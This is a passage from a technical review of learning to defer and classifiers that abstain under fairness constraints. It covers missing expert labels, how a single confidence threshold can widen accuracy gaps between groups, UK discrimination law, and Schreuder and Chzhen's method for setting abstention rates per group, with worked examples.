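The figures are changes in accuracy compared with the classifier alone. Pooling worked when the experts were good at most categories. When each expert knew only half the categories, pooling made the system less accurate than the classifier alone, because a gate trained on pooled decisions has no information about which half the current expert knows. The test puts pooling at a disadvantage, since the researchers deliberately gave the experts different strengths. Real judges may have more in common. The 2018 experiments did not test this, because each system worked with the same simulated expert it had trained on.

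The adaptive system builds on *Learning to Defer to a Population*, which introduced a gate that uses a small set of an expert's past decisions to determine whether to defer. The system can therefore work with a new expert without being retrained.

Even a single expert's performance may change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' deferral gate uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, and it was more accurate than a standard gate designed for an expert whose performance stays the same. The experts in their tests were simulated, although in one test they followed the accuracy curves of real annotators.

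### Why ordinary records are not enough

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains why even years of past expert decisions may be unsuitable for training. In online fraud detection, for example, a model handles most purchases and analysts review perhaps the hardest 5%. Learning to defer needs an analyst's decision on the other 95% too. The reviewed purchases don't represent the rest, because the model selected them for being difficult. An analyst who makes many mistakes on these might make very few on ordinary purchases.

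The same problem recurs once the system is deployed. It collects expert decisions only on the cases it defers, so its records are unsuitable for retraining it when fraudsters change their methods.

The true outcomes can be missing as well. If an analyst blocks a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. A defendant held in jail has no opportunity to reoffend, so the data can't show whether the judge was right. Leitão and colleagues call this the problem of selective labels. It is particularly serious for an equalised-odds penalty, which depends on the true outcomes in each group. If judges detain more people from one group, that group's error rates are calculated from a smaller and less typical set of defendants.

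### Training with few expert decisions

One solution is to predict the missing expert decisions. Mozannar and Sontag proposed training a model on the cases the expert has labelled, using it to predict where the expert would err on the rest, and training the deferral system on those predictions. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, describes a later version by Hemmer and colleagues that learns from labelled and unlabelled cases together. In tests, a few expert decisions per category were enough. Leitão and colleagues warn that such predictions become unreliable when the labelled cases differ systematically from the others.

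In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) instead estimate the missing decisions while training the gate. They deleted between 20% and 70% of the expert decisions in several data sets and measured the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. On a photograph task with two simulated experts, the accuracy of a baseline adapted from the 2018 method fell from 75.4% with complete data to 67.7% with 70% of the decisions missing. The accuracy of their method fell only to 71.2%. Two versions of Hemmer and colleagues' approach did worse than the baseline, at 65.5% and 66.5%.

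The losses were smaller on medical images labelled by real people. With two experts and 70% of the decisions missing, the baseline fell from 89.5% to 87.1% and Nguyen and colleagues' method fell to 88.4%. With 30% missing, their method scored 90.5%, higher than with complete data, so differences of about a point may not mean much. These tests show that learning to defer can work with real human decisions and incomplete records. But Nguyen and colleagues deleted decisions at random, while a fraud team's records lack decisions on the cases that were easy for the model.

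A designer who can still collect decisions can do better by choosing which ones to request. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one of several experts about each training case, and are more likely to ask when the answer could change which gate looks best. They then weight each answer by the inverse of its chance of being requested, so a decision requested with probability 0.2 counts five times, to make up for similar cases they skipped. On ten standard data sets with simulated experts, this was about as accurate as asking every expert about every case, with less than 40% of the requests.

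The weighting also corrects for non-random selection, but only when each relevant case has some chance of review. If a fraud team never reviews purchases the model is confident about, weighting can't recover the missing information. The team would have to send analysts a few of these purchases at random. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) takes another approach that doesn't need a complete training record. Its system learns case by case from feedback on whichever decision-maker it chose.

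Ramgolam and colleagues' system needed the fewest decisions per expert, about 50, to come close to the accuracy of a system trained on all the expert's decisions. Each expert had to be consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of case. The expert in the 2018 experiments whose predictions flipped at random would not meet that condition.

Nguyen and colleagues, DeSalvo and colleagues, and Ramgolam and colleagues all measured accuracy rather than fairness between groups, and measuring fairness requires more data. If 50 decisions divide evenly between two groups and two outcomes, each combination has about 12. If an expert's actual false positive rate is 20% in both groups, the measured difference between the groups has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A penalty based on 50 decisions could therefore push the system to correct a bias that the expert doesn't have.

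## How one confidence threshold for everyone can widen group gaps

The simplest deferral rule sets one confidence cut-off for everyone and passes cases below it to the expert. The model's error rate is usually lower on the cases it keeps than on all cases. However, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that the error rate may not fall for the group where it was already highest, and can even rise.

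### Five data sets with a misleading cue

Jones and colleagues chose five data sets on which earlier work had shown that models rely on a shortcut. In one, the model must detect fluid around a patient's lung from a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can score well by detecting the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed.

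| Data set | Task | Misleading cue | Group with the lowest accuracy | That group's accuracy as abstentions increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | gender | blond men | fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | background | waterbirds on land | rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung? | support device, such as a chest tube | patients with fluid and no device | rose and fell |
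| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | mention of Christianity | toxic comments that mention Christianity | rose and fell |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | words such as "never" | "neither" pairs with such words | rose slowly |

Each group combines a true label with the presence or absence of the cue. Accuracy among blond men is therefore the model's true positive rate for men. Comparing it with accuracy among blond women tests one of the two conditions of equalised odds on the cases the model decides. Some groups are tiny, such as blond men, who appear in 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training photographs.

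The models were ordinary neural networks, trained for average performance without information about the groups. As they abstained more, their average accuracy rose on all five data sets. On MultiNLI every group gained, but the gap between the two worst groups grew from 12 points to 20 when the model abstained on half of all cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

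These data sets are deliberately hard tests. For CheXpert-device, Jones and colleagues selected the training X-rays so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them.

### How abstaining can lower accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which combines the model's confidence in a prediction with whether the prediction is right. If a two-category model gives its own answer probability p, its confidence is ½ log(p / (1 − p)). The margin equals this confidence if the answer is right and its negative if the answer is wrong. At p = 0.9, the margin is 1.1 for a right answer and −1.1 for a wrong one, and at p = 0.5 it is zero.

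A confidence threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. Accuracy on the remaining cases is

P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

Abstaining therefore helps a group only if errors are more common among the removed cases than among the rest. The invented figures below show how the same threshold can help one group and harm another.

| | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) |
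|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 675 | 20 |
| Unsure and right | 90 | 25 |
| Unsure and wrong | 60 | 25 |
| Confident and wrong | 75 | 30 |
| Accuracy if the model decides every case | 85% | 45% |
| Accuracy if it abstains when unsure | 90% | 40% |

Abstaining when the model is unsure raises average accuracy from 81% to 87%, but it widens the accuracy gap between the groups from 40 points to 50. In group B, the model is right in half of its unsure predictions and only 40% of its confident ones, so abstaining removes its better predictions.

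The same thing happens when margins follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1, a threshold of 1 raises accuracy from 84% to 96% for a group with an average margin of 1, but lowers it from 40% to 32% for a group with an average margin of −0.25. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and a wider family of symmetric distributions, more abstention raises a group's accuracy if the model starts out right at least half the time on that group, and lowers it otherwise. On CelebA, accuracy for the worst group was below 50% before any abstention.

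Recent results fit this rule. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tests three models that classify photographs by comparing them with text descriptions. When the descriptions of the Waterbirds photographs used only "waterbird" or "landbird", all three models misclassified more than half of the worst group, and that group's error rate rose as the models abstained more. For OpenAI's CLIP model, it rose from 57.2% to 60.8% as the target coverage fell from 90% to 70%, while the overall error rate fell from 27.9% to 24.6%. When the descriptions named 200 bird species, all three models correctly classified more than half of the worst group, and its error rate fell as the models abstained more.

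But a group that starts above 50% accuracy isn't guaranteed to improve. In Jones and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group started above 50%, and its accuracy rose and then fell. The margins in these groups had a long tail of confident errors, which the proof does not cover.

A group can also become more accurate and still fall further behind. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared the real classifier with an imaginary one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers, but at random, regardless of group. In the example above, the real model keeps 695 of its 810 right answers and 105 of its 190 wrong ones. Applying those proportions to both groups would give group B an accuracy of 56% instead of 40%. The real classifiers were substantially less accurate on the worst group than the imaginary one.

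The worst group can keep up with the others only if borderline cases, those with a margin near zero, are more common in it than elsewhere. If the model errs on 40% of the worst group and 10% of everyone else, Jones and colleagues' proof implies that borderline cases must be at least four times as common in the worst group. The larger the initial gap, the harder this condition is to meet.

### Narrowing the gap before abstaining

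Jones and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the gap before the model abstained. They retrained the models with group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss. The differences between groups became much smaller when the models classified every case. When the models abstained, accuracy in the worst group rose consistently, at about the same rate as for the imaginary classifier, although it fell slightly short on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

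Equal accuracy at full coverage doesn't guarantee that a shared threshold won't widen group gaps, because the effect of abstaining depends on the whole distribution of margins. Group DRO also turned out to make those distributions similar across groups. It requires each person's group label during training, but not when the model is in use.

The exceptions included two groups in MultiNLI, where accuracy dropped when the model decided very few cases. Jones and colleagues read the 20 most confident predictions in those groups and found that 17 of the examples were mislabelled. At very low coverage, a few mislabelled examples can therefore cause a measured fall in accuracy.

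### Results on income and reoffending data

Most of those groups combine a label and a shortcut, and are not groups that discrimination law protects. Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, tested abstention on standard fairness data, with groups defined by characteristics such as race, gender and age. They compared four ways of estimating uncertainty against random abstention and methods designed for fairness. The table gives some of their results for predicting income from US census data. Its error-rate gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates, not their average.

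| | Error rate | Demographic-parity gap | Error-rate gap | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 22% | 18 points | 17 points | 100% |
| Random abstention | 22% | 17 points | 15 points | 88% |
| Abstention when uncertain (most accurate version) | 18% | 19 points | 15 points | 83% |
| Thresholds adjusted for demographic parity | 23% | 3 points | 14 points | 100% |
| Thresholds adjusted for equalised odds | 23% | 10 points | 8 points | 100% |

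Abstaining on uncertain cases reduced errors but affected fairness no more than abstaining at random did. Adjusting the thresholds for equalised odds halved the error-rate gap between groups and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Rosenblatt and Witter report that methods that never abstained did best on five of the six fairness metrics. This is weaker evidence against abstention than it sounds, because those methods were designed to improve fairness. The comparison mostly shows that aiming for fairness works better than not aiming for it. The five metrics also overlap, since two compare how often each group receives a positive prediction and three compare error rates. The exception, predictive parity, requires positive predictions to be right equally often in each group, and none of the fairness methods targeted it.

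The count of five out of six applies only to the income data, but abstaining did not consistently improve fairness on the other data sets either. On COMPAS, with defendants grouped by gender, the most accurate abstaining method cut the error rate from 32% to 29%. The gap in error rates between the two groups went from 19 to 22 points, well within the variation between runs.

Abstention therefore did not reliably widen the gaps in these tests, although it had in Jones and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Rosenblatt and Witter used broader groups, which did not isolate the cases where a shortcut fails. They also compared the methods at abstention rates of 25% or less.

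A stricter threshold can give a different result even on COMPAS. In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a model without using race and sorted its predictions by confidence. Among its least confident predictions, the model missed 54% of white reoffenders and 41% of Black reoffenders, a gap of 13 points. Among predictions with confidence above 0.8, which a threshold of 0.8 would keep, it missed 39% of white reoffenders and 2% of Black reoffenders, a gap of 37 points.

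Ni and colleagues suspect that the model learned from biased labels. Another explanation is that its confident predictions for Black defendants were more often "will reoffend". Such predictions miss few reoffenders but wrongly flag more of the people who would not reoffend. Either way, the decisions left to the model would be further from equalised odds than the uncertain ones it deferred.

### Why limiting the overall deferral rate isn't enough

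In the invented example, the model abstains on exactly 20% of people, including half of group B but only a sixth of group A. Sahoo and colleagues found similar differences on Waterbirds. When they used the species names and aimed for 80% coverage, coverage in the least-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. They prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership.

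A different measure of confidence reduced that shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second set of photographs, the same change raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points. The groups in both data sets were image backgrounds or settings, so the figures don't show how large the gaps between groups of people would be. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstention based on confidence disproportionately affects small subgroups, which checks on broad groups can miss.

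Being deferred more often can help or harm a group, depending on how accurate the expert is. Suppose the 200 deferred people in the example go to an expert who errs on 20% of cases in both groups. The whole system is then 88% accurate for group A and 60% for group B. The difference is 28 points, down from 40 with no deferral, even though it has widened among the cases the model decides. If the expert instead errs on 60% of the deferred cases from group B, the system's accuracy for that group is 40%, and the difference is 48 points. The deferral rate is 20% in both situations, so limiting the overall rate cannot by itself make the system fair.

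The designer can add a limit for each group, as Schreuder and Chzhen do, or change the reasons for abstaining. Lenders and colleagues built a classifier that abstains on predictions that look unfair as well as on uncertain ones. The classifier first searches for suspicious patterns. For example, the model might predict a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of other people with one. When a person fits such a pattern, the system compares the prediction with the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured group, such as white men.

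When a prediction looks unfair, the system passes it to a human reviewer with an explanation if the model is confident, and reverses it automatically if the model is unsure. Lenders and colleagues report that, among the cases the system decides, groups differ less in error rates and in rates of positive decisions. Some of this improvement comes from the automatic reversals, not from human review.

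### Whether a neutral threshold can be unlawful

A threshold that sends one group to human review more often might also break discrimination law. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse this under the UK's Equality Act 2010, using lending and the risk of reoffending as examples. In their version of abstention, a person makes every decision and sees the model's advice unless the model is too uncertain.

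They think direct discrimination is unlikely, although the question is still open. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and the law allows no justification for it, with narrow exceptions. Using a neutral criterion can count as direct discrimination if the criterion corresponds almost exactly to the characteristic, as pregnancy does to sex. A model's uncertainty is too loosely connected to a protected characteristic, because it also depends on data quality and how well the model fits.

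Indirect discrimination is more plausible. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold is such a rule. If a lender has poorer data on one ethnic group, more applicants from that group will go to unaided review, where they may wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The case is stronger if the lender could have corrected the model's uncertainty estimates for that group.

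The lender could reply that the threshold prevents wrong decisions, but it would then have to show that unaided staff make fewer errors on these cases. Sargeant and colleagues cite a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that most decisions to overrule an algorithm were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. The lender would also have to explain why a less discriminatory option, such as recalibrating the model or setting thresholds by group, would not be enough.

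Public bodies have a further duty to investigate possible discrimination. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. Nobody had to prove that the software was biased. By the same reasoning, a police force should check how an uncertainty threshold affects each group before using it.

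Sargeant and colleagues propose "selective friction" as an alternative. The system always shows its prediction, but adds a yellow warning flag when it is uncertain. Everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker still sees the prediction, so the approach is easier to defend as proportionate. Discrimination is still possible, because a loan officer might treat the flag as a reason to reject an applicant whom the model had rated a good risk. Sargeant and colleagues call for studies of whether such flags lead people to overrule the model more often for some groups than for others.

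## Setting the abstention rate for each group as a constraint

With one confidence threshold for everyone, the designer finds out how often the model abstains on each group only after choosing the threshold. In Schreuder and Chzhen's method, the designer instead chooses an abstention rate for each group first, and an algorithm then works out the thresholds. They presented it in July 2021 at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence.

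### The problem

The designer sets a target coverage α_s for each group s. (This α has nothing to do with α_fair, the penalty weight in the 2018 method.) The aim is then to find the classifier with the lowest error rate on the cases it decides, subject to two conditions:

- in each group s, the classifier decides exactly a share α_s of the cases
- among the decided cases, positive predictions are equally frequent in every group

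The targets can differ between groups. Suppose 70% of a bank's applicants are men and 30% are women, and the bank wants the model to decide 90% of the men's applications and 80% of the women's. Overall coverage is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%. Schreuder and Chzhen suggest that a designer could lower the coverage of a disadvantaged group to give its members more human attention. This helps them only if the loan officers judge their applications better than the model does.

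The second condition is demographic parity among the decided cases. It isn't equalised odds, because neither condition refers to the true outcomes.

The problem doesn't include an expert either. Unlike the 2018 method, it doesn't penalise an abstention, however badly someone decides the case afterwards. Only the coverage targets stop the classifier from abstaining on everything.

Schreuder and Chzhen also give a version that penalises abstention instead of setting coverage targets, but they set it aside because nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce a workable abstention rate.

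### The optimal rule

The error rate on decided cases is the share of all cases that are decided wrongly divided by the share that are decided, and changing the rule can alter both. Schreuder and Chzhen call this the main difficulty in their proof. The coverage targets help because every classifier that meets them has the same denominator. That denominator is the overall coverage, ᾱ, which is the sum of p_s × α_s over the groups, where p_s is group s's share of the population.

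The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, which are prices attached to the conditions. At the right prices, the cheapest decision on each case produces a classifier that meets the conditions overall. Each group has a multiplier λ_s for its coverage and another, γ_s, for parity. Let η be the true probability that a case is positive, and let Γ be the sum of all the γ_s. The theorem states that the best classifier abstains whenever G ≤ 0, where

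G = | (p_s / 2ᾱ) × (1 − 2η − Γ) + γ_s / 2α_s | − (p_s / 2ᾱ) × (1 − Γ) − λ_s − γ_s / 2α_s.

This becomes much simpler after multiplying through by ᾱ / p_s and defining

t_s = 1 − Γ + ᾱγ_s / (p_s α_s).

The condition G ≤ 0 is then

| η − t_s/2 | ≤ t_s/2 + ᾱλ_s / p_s.

The classifier therefore abstains on a band of scores centred on t_s/2. In the theorem, t_s/2 is also the threshold between the two labels, so cases above the band get a positive prediction and cases below it a negative one.

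Schreuder and Chzhen's printed formula for the band has t_s where it should have t_s/2, on both sides. With no fairness condition, t_s is 1, so the printed band would be centred on a score of 1 and the classifier would abstain on the cases it was most confident were positive. The error doesn't affect the method, because the theorem and the algorithm both use G.

Writing c_s for −ᾱλ_s / p_s makes the link to Chow's rule visible. The classifier abstains when

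c_s ≤ η ≤ t_s − c_s,

which is what it would do if it always took the cheapest of three options:

- predict negative, at a cost of η
- predict positive, at a cost of t_s − η
- abstain, at a cost of c_s

Without the parity condition, every γ_s is zero, t_s is 1, and the band runs from c_s to 1 − c_s. This is Chow's rule with a separate abstention cost for each group, except that the designer chooses the coverage, which determines the cost.

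The parity condition adds t_s − 1 to the loss for each positive prediction in group s. This raises the loss in groups that would otherwise receive many positive predictions and lowers it in groups that would receive few. The adjustments sum to zero when each group is weighted by its number of decided cases.

### An example with two groups of borrowers

Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants, and a positive prediction means the applicant will repay. The scores are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A, and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. The lender wants the model to decide 80% of the applications in each group.

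| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention band without parity | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| Positive predictions among decided cases | 50% | 34% |
| Abstention band with parity | 0.456 to 0.656 | 0.364 to 0.524 |
| Positive predictions among decided cases | 43% | 43% |

Parity moves group A's band up by 0.056 and group B's band down by the same amount. The model then sends a group A applicant with a score of 0.55 to a loan officer but automatically approves a group B applicant with the same score. At 0.45, it refuses the applicant from group A and sends the one from group B to the officer.

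The rule meets demographic parity but not equalised odds. Among decided applicants who would repay, the model refuses 27% in each group. Among those who would not, it approves 14% in group A and 24% in group B.

The next table gives the error rates on decided cases, averaged over the two groups.

| | Model decides everyone | Model decides 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Without parity | 26.9% | 22.2% |
| With parity | 27.2% | 22.7% |

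Schreuder and Chzhen argue that abstention lets a designer bypass the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The table supports this in one sense, since the fair classifier that abstains makes fewer errors (22.7%) than the unfair one that decides every application (26.9%). But at any given coverage, requiring parity still lowers accuracy somewhat. The gain comes from leaving the hardest fifth of applications to somebody else, which a lender could also do without requiring parity.

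### From the theorem to an algorithm

The theorem requires the true probabilities and the right multipliers, and a designer has neither. The algorithm estimates both:

1. Take any trained classifier that gives scores between 0 and 1, such as a logistic regression.
2. Collect new cases from each group. Their true outcomes aren't needed.
3. Add a tiny random number to each score.
4. Find the multipliers λ_s and γ_s that minimise a certain sum over the new cases.
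5. Put the scores and multipliers into G to decide each future case.

The sum in step 4 adds, over the groups, λ_s × α_s and the group's average value of G, with negative values counted as zero. Minimising it produces the right coverage. Raising λ_s slightly increases the first term at a rate of α_s. It also lowers G on every case in the group, which reduces the second term at a rate equal to the share of cases with G above zero, which are the cases the model decides. At the minimum the two rates are equal, so the model decides a share α_s of the group's cases. The same reasoning for γ_s gives parity.

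Schreuder and Chzhen turn the minimisation into a linear programme, which fast, reliable software can solve. The programme has one extra unknown for each new case, standing for the value of G when it is positive. Because G contains an absolute value, each case contributes two inequalities. Two groups of 5,000 cases therefore give 10,004 unknowns and 20,000 inequalities. Each inequality involves only a few of the unknowns, and solving the programme takes almost no time compared with training the original classifier.

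The random number in step 3 breaks ties. Suppose 8% of a group have the same score, and that score falls on the edge of the band. The model must then decide all of them or none, so its coverage might jump from 86% to 94% and could not reach 90%. A little noise separates the tied cases. In *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) solve the same problem differently. Their classifier gives each possible decision a probability and draws one at random, and they can make the draw nearly certain for most cases. Their method also handles more than two categories and other combinations of conditions.

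Like the separate thresholds in the 2018 method, the 2021 algorithm uses each person's group to make a decision. The code that Schreuder and Chzhen released, *Post-processing algorithm for binary classification with abstention and DP constraints*, reads the group from the last column of the data for every prediction.

### Why the new cases don't need labels

Checking coverage only requires counting the people in each group whose cases the model decides, and checking demographic parity also requires counting how many of them get a positive prediction. Neither count requires knowing who repaid, so a bank could use last month's applications without waiting years for the loans to come due.

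Another advantage is that the designer can sample each group separately. If only one applicant in twenty belongs to a minority, the bank can still collect as many applications from that minority as from everyone else, provided it knows or can estimate each group's share of the population.

Equalised odds compares people with the same true outcome, so the designer has to know the outcomes or estimate them. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, took the second course for equal opportunity, the half of equalised odds that concerns true positive rates. They let the scores stand in for the missing outcomes and estimate a group's true positive rate as

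(sum of the scores of people with a positive prediction) / (sum of everyone's scores).

Suppose 40 people in a group score 0.8 and get a positive prediction, while 60 score 0.2 and get a negative one. The estimated true positive rate is 32 / (32 + 12), or 73%. If the scores are too optimistic and only 60% of the first 40 people repay, the true rate is 24 / (24 + 12), or 67%. Collecting more unlabelled cases would not reveal the error, because their scores would be misleading in the same way. The share of positive predictions is 40% in both situations, so the error does not affect a demographic-parity condition. The 2019 method reaches equal true positive rates as the data grow, but its proof assumes that the scores converge to the true probabilities.

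Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) quantify this difference with a bound on how far a classifier can violate its conditions. The bound has two parts, one for the limited number of unlabelled cases and one for errors in estimating the conditions. The second part essentially disappears for an abstention rate, and for demographic parity when the group is known. For equalised odds it remains, and it can shrink very slowly. With ten features and few assumptions about how the outcome depends on them, a result cited in the paper bounds the estimation error by a quantity that falls with the twelfth root of the number of labelled cases, so halving that quantity takes 4,096 times as many labelled cases. Halving the first part takes about four times as many unlabelled cases.

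The drawback of immunity to bad scores is that the 2021 algorithm would come close to its coverage and parity targets even if the scores were random numbers. If the scores were accurate for men and random for women, the bank would approve equal shares of both but choose at random among the women. Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity for this weakness, and the coverage constraint does not prevent it.

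### How close to the targets the method is sure to get

Schreuder and Chzhen prove bounds that hold for any scores and any population, as long as future cases come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Let K be the number of groups, n_s the number of unlabelled cases in group s, and δ the accepted chance that the bounds fail. The basic quantity is

u(n, δ) = √( log(4K/δ) / n ) + 2/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every group's coverage differs from its target by at most u(n_s, δ/2).

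With two groups (K = 2), 5,000 unlabelled cases in each and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), replacing δ with δ/2 makes log(4K/δ) equal to log 320, or 5.77. The bound is then √(5.77 / 5,000) + 0.0004 = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. A bank that aims for 90% coverage can be confident of getting between 86.6% and 93.4%. Its loan officers, who planned for 1,000 of every 10,000 applications, could receive anywhere from 660 to 1,340.

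The bound for parity limits the difference between a group's share of positive predictions and the overall share, among decided cases. It is

(6/α_s) × u(n_s, δ) + (6/ᾱ) × (the average of u(n_s, δ), weighted by group size).

With the same numbers, u is √(5.08 / 5,000) + 0.0004 = 0.0323. If coverage is 0.9 in both groups, the bound is 12 × 0.0323 / 0.9 = 0.43. A guarantee that each group's approval rate is within 43 percentage points of the average has no practical use, since a classifier with no fairness condition would usually satisfy it. Lowering the bound to 5 points would require about 360,000 unlabelled cases per group.

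The real violations are probably far smaller. If a rule approves 20% of decided applicants, a sample of 4,500 decided cases measures that share with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The bound is much larger because it must hold for every possible population and allow for the algorithm choosing its thresholds on the same sample. It does guarantee that the violation shrinks towards zero as the unlabelled data grow, whatever the scores. But a regulator who wanted evidence of parity at a particular bank would learn more by measuring approval rates on new applications.

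A third bound limits how far the error rate can exceed that of the best classifier meeting the same conditions, and this one does depend on the quality of the scores. One part is 3/ᾱ times the average error in the scores, so at 90% coverage, scores that are off by 0.05 on average add 17 percentage points. The other part depends on the number of unlabelled cases and comes to 65 points with 5,000 per group. Like the parity bound, it shows that the method approaches the optimum with enough data, but it is too loose to be useful for a data set of ordinary size.

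### Tests on income and credit data

Schreuder and Chzhen tested the method on two standard data sets, grouping people by sex in both. Adult contains records of about 48,000 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. German credit covers 1,000 bank customers, and the task is to predict who is a good credit risk.

They trained logistic regressions and random forests on 60% of each data set. They used another 20%, with the labels removed, to set the multipliers, and the last 20% to measure the results. They set the same coverage for men and women and varied it from 80% to 99% in 20 steps, so the models abstained on 1% to 20% of people. The charts show the results of 20 repetitions.

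With logistic regression on Adult, coverage stayed close to its target for both sexes, and their shares of positive predictions converged. Accuracy in each group matched the original classifier's at fairly low abstention rates and exceeded it at higher ones. On German credit, abstaining on 1% of people was enough to keep the original accuracy while making the shares of positive predictions much more equal.

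The German results varied more between repetitions, which Schreuder and Chzhen attribute to the size of the data set. Each test set has only 200 people, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the separate figures for men and women are even less certain. The theoretical bound on coverage is also too loose to be reassuring at this size. It would be 26 points even if the 200 unlabelled customers were split equally between the sexes. The effect of 1% abstention is especially hard to assess, because that is two customers in each test set.

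Random forests often produce tied scores, because they sort people into a limited number of compartments and give everyone in the same compartments the same score. Without added noise, the random forest missed its coverage targets on Adult at the lower coverage levels, even though the data set is large. It met them after Schreuder and Chzhen added random numbers of up to 0.001 to the scores. The noise barely changed the accuracy for either sex, and they recommend always adding it.

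These experiments are good evidence that the method controls coverage and demographic parity in practice, much better than the bounds. They are weaker evidence that abstention lets a classifier meet a fairness condition without losing accuracy. The original classifier made a decision about everyone, while the new one could skip the people it was least sure about, which raises accuracy with or without a fairness condition. A comparison with an ordinary abstaining classifier at the same coverage would have shown how much requiring parity reduced accuracy.

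The accuracy figures also exclude everyone on whom the model abstained, up to a fifth of the people in the test set. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that whoever takes over these cases will decide them accurately and fairly, and they warn practitioners not to overlook this assumption. If a bank's loan officers make as many mistakes on the abstained cases as the model would have, the bank pays for their time and ends up with the same number of errors.

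## What the penalty and the rate constraint each leave uncontrolled

With a penalty on unequal error rates, a deferral lowers the loss whenever it narrows the gap between groups, but the penalty doesn't limit the number of deferrals. Schreuder and Chzhen objected that the designer therefore can't fix the reject rate, and that the experts could become very costly.

The objection is only partly fair, because Madras and colleagues' loss also contains γ, a penalty for each deferral, and raising it makes the system defer less. But users can't predict the deferral rate from γ alone. Madras and colleagues trained systems with many values of γ and plotted the resulting rates. In one analysis they ran more than 1,000 combinations of settings on COMPAS, and low deferral rates were much more common with the strongly biased expert than with the ordinary one. A court that had found a suitable γ for one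 judge could get a different workload after retraining the system for another. In *Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm*, Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024) similarly write that the 2018 method penalises high abstention rates but has no robust way to control either abstention or fairness.

The deferral rate also affects how much the method helps. With the accurate expert, Madras and colleagues found that the advantage of learning to defer over rejection learning was much larger among systems that deferred often. A court that can defer only a few cases should expect a smaller advantage.

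The amount of computation the trial and error takes depends on the version of the method. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* warns that each new charge may require training another deferral rule from scratch. The simpler 2018 version only repeats its random search over thresholds. That search could also enforce a limit by discarding every combination of thresholds that defers more than 10% of cases.

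### An example with two groups of defendants

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B are the same size and contain only defendants who would not reoffend, so the only possible error is a false positive. The model wrongly flags 30% of group A and 20% of group B, while the judge wrongly flags 10% and 20%. The gate cannot distinguish between cases within a group, so only the share it defers from each group matters.

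| Who goes to the judge | Deferral rate | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| A fifth of A | 10% | 26% | 20% | 6 points |
| Half of A | 25% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Half of A and all of B | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The last two rows have the same errors and the same gap, so a loss that combines error with a fairness penalty is the same for both, even though the judge has three times as much work in the last row. Schreuder and Chzhen warned about this situation. Adding any positive penalty for deferring prevents it, because the judge is no better than the model on group B.

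Now suppose the court has time for only 10% of cases. The best it can do is to send a fifth of group A to the judge, which leaves a gap of 6 points. The designer tries to reach that rate by minimising

average error + gap + c × deferral rate,

where the gap has a weight of 1 and c is the charge for each deferral. If the system defers a share a of group A, up to half, and nobody from group B, the three terms are 0.25 − 0.1a, 0.1 − 0.2a and 0.5ca. They add up to

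0.35 − (0.3 − 0.5c) × a.

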